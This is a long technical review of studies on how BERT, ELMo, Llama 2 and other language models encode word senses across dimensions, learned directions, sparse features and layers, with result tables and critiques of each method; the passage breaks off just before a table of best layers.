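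These numbers depend on the bell-curve assumption. After a certain number of dimensions, adding another sometimes lowered the estimated information about a property, although the true amount cannot fall. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms that some dimensions fit the assumption badly. The program can overlook such dimensions even if they are informative.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, joined the vectors from all layers of a model and trained a linear classifier on them. They ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights, then retrained the classifier on more and more of the top dimensions until its accuracy was within half a point of the original. The table shows how many dimensions this took.

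| Task | BERT (of 9,984) | ELMo (of 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 307 (10%) |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 1,000 (10%) | 983 (32%) |
| Detailed syntactic role | 1,500 (15%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Semantic tagging, which assigns each word a general category of meaning, is the closest of these to word sense, but its categories are much coarser than WordNet's senses. By this measure, it needs no more dimensions than part of speech does.

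Durrani and colleagues also made a comparison that SWT lacks. They kept 20% of the dimensions, set the rest to zero and tested the classifier without retraining it.

| Task and model | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Semantic tags, BERT | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Semantic tags, ELMo | 93.3 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 58.3 |
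| Detailed syntactic role, BERT | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The choice of dimensions makes a very large difference for part of speech but a smaller one for semantic tags in ELMo, where the best fifth of the dimensions beats a random fifth by only five points. Information can therefore fit into 10% of the dimensions and still be present in the others.

### Why rankings of dimensions mislead

Researchers usually derive a ranking of dimensions from a classifier, then evaluate the ranking with the same classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that a good score may then be due to the classifier rather than the ranking. They tested three rankings, each with both the linear classifier and the bell-curve classifier of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. The third ranking uses no classifier and sorts dimensions by the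 difference between the average vectors for each value of a property, such as past and present for tense.

The tests covered 156 combinations of 13 grammatical properties, nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. In almost half of them, the top-ranked dimensions did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked ones, whichever classifier was used. In the rest, one classifier could do better with random dimensions, or even with the ranking reversed, than the other did with the dimensions it had ranked highest. With small sets of dimensions, the linear classifier also did better with the bell-curve classifier's ranking than with its own.

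Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top dimensions while the model was running. In layer 2, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero without affecting the predicted words. Shifting the values towards the average for another grammatical category changed the predictions far more effectively. When they shifted 50 dimensions in layer 2 to change the gender of Spanish words, the model predicted the right word in a different gender 37% of the time. Setting the same 50 to zero never did this. So masking dimensions with zeros, as SWT does, can have little effect on predictions even when the model uses those dimensions.

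Ranking dimensions by averages usually worked best for these changes, although the classifiers tended to do worse with it. Unlike the variance ratio, this ranking doesn't account for variation within each group, so a dimension can rank high just because its numerical range is large.

This ranking also gave the most consistent results across languages. Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. This overlap shows only that the two languages share a direction for number, not that particular dimensions encode it. If the difference between singular and plural is nearly the same vector in both languages, its largest coordinates will match whichever axes one uses.

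A similar problem affects any comparison between top and random dimensions: the top ones would separate the groups better even if no dimension had a special connection to the distinction being tested. Suppose the difference between the average past-tense vector and the average present-tense vector pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions. By chance, the 35 largest coordinates would hold about 26% of its squared length, while a random 35 would hold about 5%. If the other variation were equal in all directions, the top 35 would keep about half of the distance between the two groups relative to that variation, and the random 35 about a fifth.

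Repeating the procedure on randomly rotated vectors would separate the two explanations. If 35 dimensions are enough for tense in BERT's own vectors but 200 are needed after rotation, BERT's dimensions do concentrate the information. The test requires one matrix multiplication and a second run, and it would work equally well for SWT.

Even a clear result for tense wouldn't settle whether single dimensions encode word senses. Past tense means much the same for thousands of verbs, so a model can use the same few dimensions for all of them. The difference between a financial and a riverside *bank* concerns one word, and English has far more such distinctions than BERT has dimensions, so BERT can't give each one its own dimension.

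### A learned projection for senses

For a word with two senses, nearest-centroid classification already uses just one direction. If c₁ and c₂ are the centroids, a vector u is closer to the first by cosine similarity whenever

u · (c₁/|c₁| − c₂/|c₂|) > 0

In the first *bank* example, with centroids (3.5, 1.5) and (1, 3), this direction is (0.603, −0.555). Projecting the vector of the new sentence about the boat, (2, 3), onto it gives −0.46, which indicates the riverside sense. BERT's good results with centroids thus show that one direction often separates a pair of senses well. They don't show how many dimensions the direction involves, or whether different words share directions.

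Coenen and colleagues looked for directions that many words share. They trained a matrix that turns BERT's 768 numbers into m new ones, each a weighted sum of all 768. They trained it to raise the average similarity between vectors with the same sense and lower it between vectors with different senses, so unlike SWT, their method takes the differences between senses into account. They limited how far the two averages could move, because otherwise the matrix pushed already well-separated senses further apart. The training words had at least two senses in SemCor and at least two examples of each sense.

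They then repeated their nearest-centroid WSD test on the new vectors. As a control, they did the same with random matrices of the same shape.

| New dimensions (m) | Trained projection | Random projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 3.4 |
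| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 4.3 |

The best trained projection gained only 0.4 points over the original vectors, or about 30 of the 7,253 test words. The score falls little as m shrinks. The trained projection loses nothing with 128 dimensions, a sixth of the original number, though with 16 it scores barely above the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8.

Random projections hold up well too, because they roughly preserve the angles between vectors. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, their similarity after a random projection to m dimensions is typically off by about (1 − c²)/√m. For c = 0.5, that is 0.03 with 512 dimensions and 0.19 with 16. A score of 70.5 at 512 dimensions is therefore almost no evidence of where BERT stores sense. But the trained projection's advantage over random ones at 64 dimensions and below shows that some directions carry more sense information than others, and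 that the training found directions that also work on new texts.

These results suggest that a moderate number of directions, perhaps around a hundred, carry sense for all the words in the test together. Each direction can combine all 768 of BERT's original dimensions, so the results don't show that a small number of those dimensions carry sense.

Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT represents meaning and syntax in separate sets of directions. They compared their projection with one trained by other researchers to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. When they multiplied the two matrices, the singular values of the product fell towards zero faster than those of either matrix alone, which they take as a sign that the two projections use directions at right angles to each other. But products of unrelated random matrices tend to behave similarly, so this comparison needs a random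 control.

### Directions found without sense labels

PCA, which Jiang tried before SWT, finds the axes of greatest variation without using sense labels. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds axes whose values are as independent of one another as possible. Aida and Bollegala (2024), in *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions Specified for Contextual and Temporal Semantic Changes*, tested whether a few such axes are enough to tell whether a word's meaning differs between two sentences. They compared XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, with XL-LEXEME, a version other researchers had fine-tuned for this task.

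For each pair of sentences, the word was judged to have the same meaning if the distance between its two vectors, measured on the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the axes, was below a threshold. With XL-LEXEME, less than 10% of the PCA axes did as well as all the original dimensions. With XLM-RoBERTa, the original dimensions did slightly better than PCA. ICA did worse in both models.

A "sense dimension" here is an axis along which vectors vary a lot, for whatever reason. PCA used no information about meaning, so its top axes may work well only because they capture most of the variation of every kind. Comparing them with the same number of random directions would show whether they capture meaning particularly well.

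ICA's poor result may also have a technical cause. When all axes are kept, PCA only shifts and rotates the vectors, so the distances between them stay the same. Standard ICA also rescales the axes to have equal variance, so an axis that is mostly noise affects distances as much as any other. Aida and Bollegala mention another disadvantage of ICA. They had to sort its axes by how skewed their values were, which may have little to do with how useful the axes are.

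The paper is inconsistent about where sense axes come from. Its abstract describes a small number of them in the original model, which fine-tuning then spreads over all dimensions. Its discussion of the results instead describes no obvious axes before fine-tuning and clear ones after. The scores fit the second description better, at least for comparing pairs of sentences. In the paper's tests on changes in a word's meaning over time, which it also covers, the top 5% to 20% of PCA axes did better than all the original dimensions even before fine-tuning.

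### Scales between opposite senses

Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, defined their directions in advance. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, such as *right* and *wrong* in the moral sense, and averaged BERT's vectors over the example sentences for each sense. The difference between the two averages is a direction that serves as a scale from one sense to its opposite. WordNet lists *black* and *white* as opposites both as colours and as ethnicities, so the pair has two separate scales.

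SensePOLAR describes a new vector x with a list of scores p, one per scale, chosen so that the scales' directions, each multiplied by its score, add up to x. With 1,763 scales and only 768 dimensions, many lists of scores would work, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The score on one scale therefore depends on which other scales are in the collection. For example, adding scales for near-synonyms of *right* and *wrong* would divide the same information among several scales.

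Replacing BERT's vectors with these scores changed the results on most language tasks only slightly. This gives some reassurance that the method works, but it doesn't show that the scales' labels are correct. If the scales' directions span all 768 dimensions, the original vector can be calculated exactly from the scores, but the same would be true of 1,763 random directions.

A survey by Engler and colleagues provides more relevant evidence. They showed people a word in context with its five strongest-scoring scales and five random ones from the weaker half, and asked them to choose the five that described the word best. People chose the strongest scale 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and both of the two strongest 56% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. In another test, people saw the ten strongest scales for an ambiguous word and had to identify which of two senses it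 had. They were correct about 95% of the time, but Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand.

SensePOLAR represents a sense as a pattern of scores on many scales, each of which uses all of BERT's dimensions. Each scale runs between two opposites, so none runs from the financial *bank* to the riverside one. Some scores reflect what people write about rather than what a word means. For instance, *doctor* lies far towards the guilty end of the innocent–guilty scale.

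### Sparse codes

Sparse coding learns a large collection of directions and describes each vector as a combination of only a few of them. Berend introduced it for word sense disambiguation with contextual embeddings in *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020). With the embeddings as the rows of a matrix E, the method looks for a matrix of directions D and a matrix of coefficients α that minimise

½ ‖E − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁

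The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the embeddings. The second, like the penalty in SWT, pushes coefficients towards zero, so each word has only a few active directions.

In *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, Ficsor and Berend (2021) tested whether 3,000 directions help identify WordNet's 45 broad categories of meaning. The financial *bank* belongs to the group category and the riverside *bank* to the natural object category. For each coordinate and category, they measured how much the coordinate's values differed between words in the category and all other words. They used these differences as weights to turn each vector into 45 numbers, one per category, and predicted the category with the largest number.

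They ran this on both the sparse coefficients and BERT's ordinary dimensions, after decorrelating the coordinates of each. They trained on SemCor and tested on the standard WSD collection without SemEval-07. The table gives the accuracy for the cased 12-layer BERT.

| Method | Numbers per word at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on complete vectors | 768 | 74.0 |
| Category weights on sparse coefficients | 45 | 69.5 |
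| Berend's 2020 method, adapted to categories | 45 | 65.2 |
| Category weights on ordinary dimensions | 45 | 65.0 |
| PCA, then logistic regression | 45 | 57.5 |

The sparse coefficients scored 4.5 points higher than the ordinary dimensions under the same weighting method, and they also scored higher in every other model that Ficsor and Berend tested. This suggests that learned directions match categories of meaning better than single dimensions do. Part of the advantage may come from having 3,000 coefficients to weight instead of 768.

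The final 45 numbers are as close as any of these studies comes to labelled dimensions of meaning, but each is a weighted sum over all the coefficients. The categories are also much broader than senses, so the method cannot distinguish two senses in the same category.

### Sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that also learns a large set of directions, usually called features. For a vector x from a language model, it calculates how active each feature is and then rebuilds the vector:

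x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its activity, which is zero for most features. Many researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. If each does, *space* should activate one feature in a sentence about astronauts and another in a sentence about a gap between teeth.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They counted a pair as correct if the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences when the meaning was the same, and different when the meaning was different. The table shows the accuracy of three publicly available autoencoders, compared with 50% for guessing.

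| Language model | Accuracy | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meaning, same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 70% |

The last column follows from the other two because the test has equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. In GPT-2, the top feature was the same for 62% of the different-meaning pairs. In those pairs, it apparently represents the word or something else that both sentences share. In the other two models, the top feature was about equally likely to stay the same whether or not the meaning changed.

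To see what some of these features represent, Minegishi and colleagues calculated which next words they make more likely. The list for *space* in the astronaut sentence included *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*, and the list for *space* as the gap between teeth included *layout* and *vacated*. The feature for *ball* in the sense of a dance seems to represent the letters of the word rather than the dance. They interpret it as representing the dance because its list includes *park*, but *park* is more likely there because of *ballpark*. The same list also contains "oons", "oon" and "istics", which would complete *balloons*, *balloon* and *ballistics*.

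Minegishi and colleagues also report that when a word has different meanings in two sentences, its feature activities are less similar across the sentences than GPT-2's own vectors are. This is weak evidence that the features separate meanings, because the same could hold when the word has the same meaning in both sentences. GPT-2's vectors all tend to be similar, while feature activities are mostly zeros and so tend to be dissimilar.

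Training autoencoders with more features improved accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off at roughly 49,000 features, about 64 times the number of dimensions in GPT-2. Other researchers had designed autoencoders to rebuild vectors more accurately with fewer active features, but these did no better on this test than the basic design.

The test uses only the most active feature, and the researchers acknowledge that this feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Two occurrences of *bank* could share a strong feature for the word itself and differ in a weaker one for money or rivers. The test would count the pair as an error even though the autoencoder had separated the senses. Training a simple classifier on all the active features, and checking how many it needs for each word, would detect such cases.

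## Why do different layers of ELMo and BERT give different answers?

Every method described so far uses vectors from one layer or a combination of a few, and the choice of layer can reverse the result. ELMo's layer 0 depends only on how a word is spelled. Each later layer mixes in more of the sentence, so the vector for *bank* depends less on the word itself and more on its context. A measure that scores a layer higher when occurrences of the same word have similar vectors will therefore tend to favour low layers, while one that requires telling one sense of *bank* from another will favour higher layers.

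### Six measures on one version of ELMo

The 1,024-dimension version of ELMo is a good example. The first four rows of the table come from Jiang's thesis, and the last two come from Peters and colleagues, who tested only the two LSTM layers.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group similarity | 0.593 | 0.478 | 0.393 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.601 |
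| Correlation with WordNet distances | 0.185 | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| Dimensions masked by SWT, on average | 179 | 198 | 608 |
| Word sense disambiguation (F1) | – | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Part of speech (accuracy) | – | 97.3 | 96.8 |

The human ratings cover 2,003 pairs of words, each shown in a sentence. The WordNet row compares the averages of large sense groups before any masking. For part of speech, Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

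No single layer is best, even within one small model. Layer 0 has the tightest groups, layers 0 and 1 tie on human ratings, layer 1 leads on WordNet and part of speech, and layer 2 leads on disambiguation.

Some of these rankings are unreliable. After SWT's masking, the WordNet correlations for layers 0, 1 and 2 are 0.173, 0.302 and 0.307, so layer 2 is only narrowly ahead of layer 1. Jiang computed the same kind of correlation with complete vectors in the PCA experiment and got 0.673, 0.687 and 0.721, again with layer 2 first. The rankings on human ratings are more consistent, with layer 2 doing worst in all three versions of ELMo, by 0.06 to 0.08.

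### Tight groups without any context

Layer 0 gives every occurrence of *man* the same vector, so many pairs in the "adult male" group start at the maximum similarity of 1. Adding context can only lower that similarity, so the drop in tightness from 0.593 to 0.393 isn't evidence that sense information was lost.

Jiang also measured the average similarity between the centroids of different senses, which was 0.036 in layer 0, 0.357 in layer 1 and 0.422 in layer 2. The low similarity in layer 0 is only weak evidence that it separates senses of the same word, because almost all of the pairs must involve different words. If there were 300 sense groups and each shared its word with one other group, only one pair in 299 would compare two senses of the same word. The rest would compare senses such as "inquire about" and "adult male", which a layer can separate by the spelling of the words alone.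 Even if the same-word pairs had a similarity of 1 in layer 0, they would raise the average by only about 0.003.

Layer 0's result on human ratings has a similar explanation. When the two words in a pair differ, the rating depends largely on which words they are, and a layer can capture that without the sentence. But layer 0 must still encode something about what the words mean, not just their letters.

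Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested this with analogies about word forms (*bird* is to *birds* as *goat* is to *goats*) and about meaning (*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Oslo* is to *Norway*). They trained models like ELMo with three kinds of network and tested the input layer of each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Vectors | Word forms | Meaning |
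|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Counts of letter sequences | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| Input layer, four-layer LSTM | 74.2 | 11.5 |
| Input layer, transformer | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Input layer, convolutional network | 83.6 | 26.3 |

The paper's conclusion that the input layer captures word forms "with little semantics" is fair for the LSTM but less so for the transformer, whose input layer solved almost half of the meaning analogies. Even the LSTM's input layer did much better on them than letter sequences alone. Jiang's 0.680 suggests that ELMo's layer 0 contains more word meaning than the analogies reveal, though that meaning mixes all of a word's senses together.

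### Syntax in the lower layer, sense in the upper one

The differences between ELMo's two LSTM layers are small. From layer 1 to layer 2, the disambiguation score rises from 67.4 to 69.0 and part-of-speech accuracy falls from 97.3% to 96.8%. Peters and colleagues found the same pattern in CoVe, a two-layer LSTM trained to translate. Its disambiguation score rose from 59.4 to 64.7, and its part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.8%.

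*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* extends this to deeper networks. Part of speech was easiest to read from layer 1 of 4 in the LSTM, layer 2 of 6 in the transformer and layer 3 of 16 in the convolutional network. Phrase structure was easiest to read from the same layer or a higher one, and the layers near the top were best for finding the noun that a pronoun refers to. This order is understandable if each layer adds information from more distant words. A neighbouring *the* is often enough to show that *bank* is a noun, but the clue to its sense may be ten words away.

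Because the layers contain different information, combining them often helps. On three language tasks, a learned weighting of all of ELMo's layers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than the top layer alone.

Peters and colleagues concluded in the ELMo paper that the lower layer is better for syntax and the higher one for meaning. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper for the opposite claim, that layers closer to the input are "semantically richer". They say this agrees with their own observation that SWT masks more dimensions in layers further from the input.

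Jiang and colleagues' disambiguation results also seem to favour the higher layers. The researchers report that masking hurt performance most in the ELMo layers with the lowest original scores, and suggest this is because layers close to the input have fewer dispensable dimensions. Their explanation implies that the low-scoring layers were the ones near the input.

SWT's bias against dimensions that vary within a sense group explains the mask counts better. Layer 2 vectors vary more because they reflect more of the sentence, so more of their dimensions look dispensable.

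In layer 0, SWT may have almost nothing to learn from. If every word in a group has the same spelling, the similarity is 1 both before and after masking, so the similarity term in the weight update is always zero. The number of masked dimensions then depends only on the starting weights and the l1 penalty, neither of which Jiang and colleagues report. In a group with several spellings, only pairs of words spelled differently, such as *man* and *men*, affect the weights. The increase from 179 masked dimensions to 608 is therefore not evidence that layer 0 is richer in meaning.

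### Are BERT's sense groups wider than the gaps between them?

Jiang also measured Euclidean distances and found that two BERT vectors from the same sense group were farther apart on average than the centroids of two different groups. Jiang presents this as specific to BERT, but the figures in the thesis show the same pattern in every layer that uses context.

| Model and layer | Between vectors in a group | Between centroids |
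|---|---|---|
| BERT-768, second to last | 34.4 | 19.3 |
| BERT-1024, second to last | 39.7 | 21.5 |
| ELMo-1024, layer 0 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| ELMo-1024, layer 1 | 34.6 | 27.6 |
| ELMo-1024, layer 2 | 37.6 | 23.3 |
| Flair-2048 | 49.7 | 38.5 |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the first contains distances between single vectors and the second contains distances between averages, which are naturally closer together, as with BERT's cosine similarities earlier. Suppose the vectors of each sense scatter around a centre, with an average squared distance of σ² from it, and the centres of two senses are a distance D apart. The expected squared distances are then

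- two vectors with the same sense: 2σ²
- two vectors with different senses: 2σ² + D²
- two centroids of n vectors each: 2σ²/n + D²

Jiang compared the distance between two vectors with the same sense to the distance between the averages of two senses. Averaging 100 vectors per group removes almost all the scatter from the second distance, but the first still includes all of it. The same-sense distance should instead be compared with the distance between two vectors with different senses, which we can estimate from the table. For the smaller BERT, 2σ² is about 34.4² = 1,182, and D² is about 19.3² minus a small remainder of scatter, or 361. Two vectors with different senses should therefore be about √(1,182 + 361) = 39.3 apart, compared with 34.4 for two vectors with the same sense. So BERT's vectors are closer within a sense than across senses, which agrees with the earlier estimate from cosine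 similarities.

Jiang calls the distances "normalized" without defining the term, but the program appears to have divided each dimension by its standard deviation. If so, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors should be twice the number of dimensions, or 1,536 for the smaller BERT. The squares of the two distances in the smaller BERT's row add up to 1,555. In all ten contextual layers that the thesis covers, the sum is within 5% of the predicted value.

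On this reading, dividing the first squared distance by twice the number of dimensions gives the share of all variation that lies within senses. This share is 59% in layer 1 of the largest ELMo, 69% in layer 2 and 77% in both BERT models. Groups are "wider than the gaps" when differences between the groups account for less than half of the variation. That is unsurprising, since a vector also reflects grammar, position and neighbouring words, and most of the sense groups compared belong to different words.

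Groups that are widely spread can still be easy to separate. In the earlier example of *ask*, the two requests are 10 apart, while the two centroids are only 2 apart.

### Context-specific is not the same as sense-specific

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vectors change from one sentence to another, using words that appear in at least five different contexts. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between its occurrences, whatever their senses, minus the average similarity between random words in the same layer. Self-similarity was 1 in ELMo's layer 0 and fell towards the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and the decoder GPT-2.

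This matches the fall in within-group similarity in Jiang's thesis, and the correction for random words rules out one alternative explanation. Anisotropy generally grows towards the upper layers and raises raw similarities, so the real drop is steeper than the drop in raw similarity. Jiang took BERT's vectors from the second-to-last layer, where anisotropy is much higher than in the last, so their raw similarities are particularly hard to compare with those of other layers.

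Upper layers are more context-specific, but they do not necessarily separate senses better. Low self-similarity shows that a layer responds to context, and that response may have little to do with sense. The words with the lowest self-similarity across ELMo's layers were *and*, *of*, *'s*, *the* and *to*, which hardly have distinct senses. They occur in very varied sentences, and Ethayarajh concludes that variety of context influences a word's vectors more than its number of senses does.

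Ethayarajh's second argument is less convincing. Ethayarajh reports that, in every layer, a single fixed vector per word could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual embeddings, and takes this as evidence that the models don't assign each word one of a few sense vectors.

The 5% can't come from the formula as printed. The formula gives the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the best single direction. In ELMo's layer 0, all occurrences of a word have the same vector, so the share is 100%. In any layer where a word's vectors have similar lengths, the share must be at least as high as their average cosine similarity. The program may have subtracted the word's average vector first, but then the result would describe the differences between occurrences rather than how well a fixed vector could replace them.

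The paper's last experiment reduced each word's contextual embeddings to one fixed vector, their first principal component, and compared the similarities between these vectors with human ratings. On SimLex-999, a standard set of rated word pairs, the correlation was 0.315 for BERT's layer 1 and 0.233 for layer 12. For ELMo it was 0.276 for layer 1 and 0.215 for layer 2. Low layers did better here, as they did on the ratings Jiang used. A test with one vector per word doesn't measure how well a layer distinguishes senses, so these results don't conflict with ELMo's better disambiguation in layer 2.

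### Choosing among a word's senses or among all senses

Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021), in *LMMS Reloaded*, tested every layer of 14 models, including six versions of BERT. They used nearest-centroid classification, with centroids from SemCor, on 14,645 words from another corpus. They left out sentences with senses that SemCor lacks, so no score depends on falling back to the most frequent sense. These are the rounded F1 scores for some layers of the 24-layer BERT:

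| Layer | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 53 | 58 | 68 | 71 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 72 |

Layer 0 scores 53 although it has no access to the surrounding words. The averages for a word's senses can differ even at this layer, for instance if one sense occurs mostly in the plural. The baseline for the other layers is therefore 53, not zero. Most of the 22-point gain from context comes in the first six layers.

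The second-to-last layer was best in five of the six BERT versions. Coenen and colleagues had found the last layer best, but the two layers' scores are close. On the standard test sets, which they also used, the last two layers of the 12-layer BERT scored 72.9 and 72.1 in the version that distinguishes capital letters, and both scored 73.5 in the version that doesn't.

BERT's training may explain the drop in the last layer, because the model has to output the original word there. *LMMS Reloaded* cites earlier work which found that models trained to fill in blanks lose some information about a word's identity in the middle layers and rebuild it near the top. The paper also has an example that fits this finding, though it is only one sentence. It uses ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to compare *square* in "The square was absolutely crowded" with three senses of the word. The similarities in the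 final layers were closer to those in the first layers than to those in the middle layers, which separated the correct sense, a public square, most clearly.

The study also tested a harder task, uninformed sense matching, where a program has to find the right sense among those of all words instead of just those of *bank*. The best layers for this were consistently lower than for ordinary disambiguation. The next table adds the best layers for clustering without labels, from *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (2022). RoBERTa, which Wang and Zhang also tested, is a BERT variant with modified training.

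| Task | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers | RoBERTa, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a word's senses | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Matching among all senses | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Clustering without labels | – | 21 | 10 |

When the candidates include senses of other words, matching a vector to the right sense requires information about both the word and its sense. In a low layer, a vector for *bank* is close to all the senses of *bank*, which rules out other words but doesn't identify which sense is meant. In a high layer, the vector reflects the topic more strongly and may be closer to a sense of *lender*. The middle layers balance the two kinds of information. In ordinary disambiguation, the candidates are all senses of the same word, so losing information about the word does no harm.

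It is harder to explain why RoBERTa's best layers are lower than BERT's in every row, since the two models have nearly the same architecture. Loureiro and colleagues call the cause of such differences elusive and suggest that even the random seed used in training could play a part. A layer number that works for one model therefore may not work for another.

### How much the choice of layer matters

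A common shortcut is to add up the vectors of the last four layers. Loureiro and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum of all layers, in which layer l gets the weight

w_l = exp(s_l / t) / (sum of exp(s_k / t) over all layers k)

Here s_l is the layer's score on the 14,645 words, written as a fraction, and t controls how strongly the weights favour the best layers. For disambiguation they recommend t = 0.005, so a layer that scores one percentage point higher gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. For matching they recommend t = 0.1, where the same difference increases the weight by only about 10%. The table gives F1 scores for the 24-layer BERT on the standard test sets.

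| Vectors | Disambiguation | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 73.3 | 53.9 |
| Sum of the last four layers | 74.0 | 52.5 |
| Best single layer | 73.9 | 58.9 |
| Weighted sum of all layers | 74.2 | 60.0 |

For disambiguation, the four options are within a point of each other, so the choice among BERT's upper layers matters little. For matching, the usual sum of the last four layers is 7.5 points worse than the weighted sum. So the choice of layer matters most when a task depends on the identity of the word as well as its sense, as many of Jiang's measures do.

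Loureiro and colleagues also computed silhouette scores, which are higher when senses form separate clusters, for 20 ambiguous words with ten examples per sense. In the larger BERT, the score was 0.156 in the first layer, 0.384 in the middle and 0.369 in the last. They conclude that final layers tend to be worse than middle ones, but the difference in BERT is tiny, and RoBERTa's last layer scored higher than its middle one (0.210 against 0.180). The first layer's low score is the clearer result, and it contrasts with Jiang's finding that sense groups are tightest near the input. The silhouette score compares senses of the same word, so separating *man* from *ask* doesn't raise a layer's score.

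### Masking helps the top of one BERT and the bottom of the other

Masking 5% of the dimensions with SWT improved disambiguation in the last ten layers of the larger BERT but only in the first three of the smaller one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ELMo's layers near the input have fewer dispensable dimensions. That could also explain the result for the larger BERT, but the result for the smaller one contradicts it.

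The amount of sense information in a layer doesn't explain the pattern either, because masking helped layers with a lot of it in the larger BERT and layers with little of it in the other model. In *LMMS Reloaded*, the last ten layers of the larger BERT scored between 71 and 75, and included its best layers. The first layers of a BERT model are among its weakest.

Rogue dimensions are another possible cause. A 5% mask removes about 38 of the smaller BERT's 768 dimensions. If one of those 38 dominates the cosine in that layer, removing it could change which labelled sentences are nearest, while removing the other 37 might have little effect. SWT might keep such a dimension in one layer and discard it in another. To check this, one could count how often the masks for each layer include dimensions 308 and 381, the outliers that Kovaleva and colleagues found in the 12-layer BERT, provided the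 model is the same copy they studied. Repeating the test with those two dimensions removed from the start would show whether the difference between the two BERTs remains.

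## Which layers separate senses in later models, and how should a layer be chosen?

In most of the tests described so far, BERT distinguished a word's senses best in its last few layers. In other models, the best layer ranges from the first fifth of the network to the end. Even within a single model, changing only the measure or the language can shift the best layer by eight layers or more.

### Early peaks in Llama, late ones in GPT-2

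Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested Llama 2, a decoder with 32 layers, on the Word-in-Context (WiC) task. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. They judged the meaning to be the same when the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold, which they set separately for each layer on 638 development pairs. The table gives the accuracy on 1,400 test pairs, with and without standardising the vectors. Guessing scores 50% and people score 80%.

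| Vector | Best layer, raw | Accuracy | Best layer, standardised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (24 layers), the word itself | 23 | 67.8 | 22 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2, the word itself | 6 | 60.9 | 11 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, the word in a second copy of the sentence | 9 | 64.5 | 8 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, the colon at the end of a prompt | 28 | 71.1 | 21 | 72.7 |

The prompt in the last row contains the sentence and asks for the word's meaning "in one word", followed by a colon.

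Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's lower layers encode word meaning and its higher layers handle prediction. Accuracy with the word's own vector does rise in the lower layers and then fall, but information about the word's meaning is still available in higher layers at other positions. When they used the vector of the preceding word in the second copy, such as *the* before the second *bank*, accuracy kept rising through the layers, much as it did with the prompt. In the upper layers, information about *bank* therefore seems easiest to find at the position from which the model predicts *bank*.

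Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models. They used homonyms, which are words with unrelated meanings, and had GPT-4o and ChatGLM4 write ten sentences for each of two meanings per word. Experts checked the sentences. For every layer, the researchers calculated a disambiguation score:

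D = (S_same − B_same) − (S_cross − B_cross)

S_same is 90 degrees minus the average angle between vectors with the same meaning, and S_cross is the same quantity for vectors with different meanings. The B terms are the equivalent quantities for random words from the same sentences, and they correct for anisotropy. A score of 10 means that, after this correction, vectors with different meanings are 10 degrees further apart than vectors with the same meaning. The table shows the best layer for some of the models.

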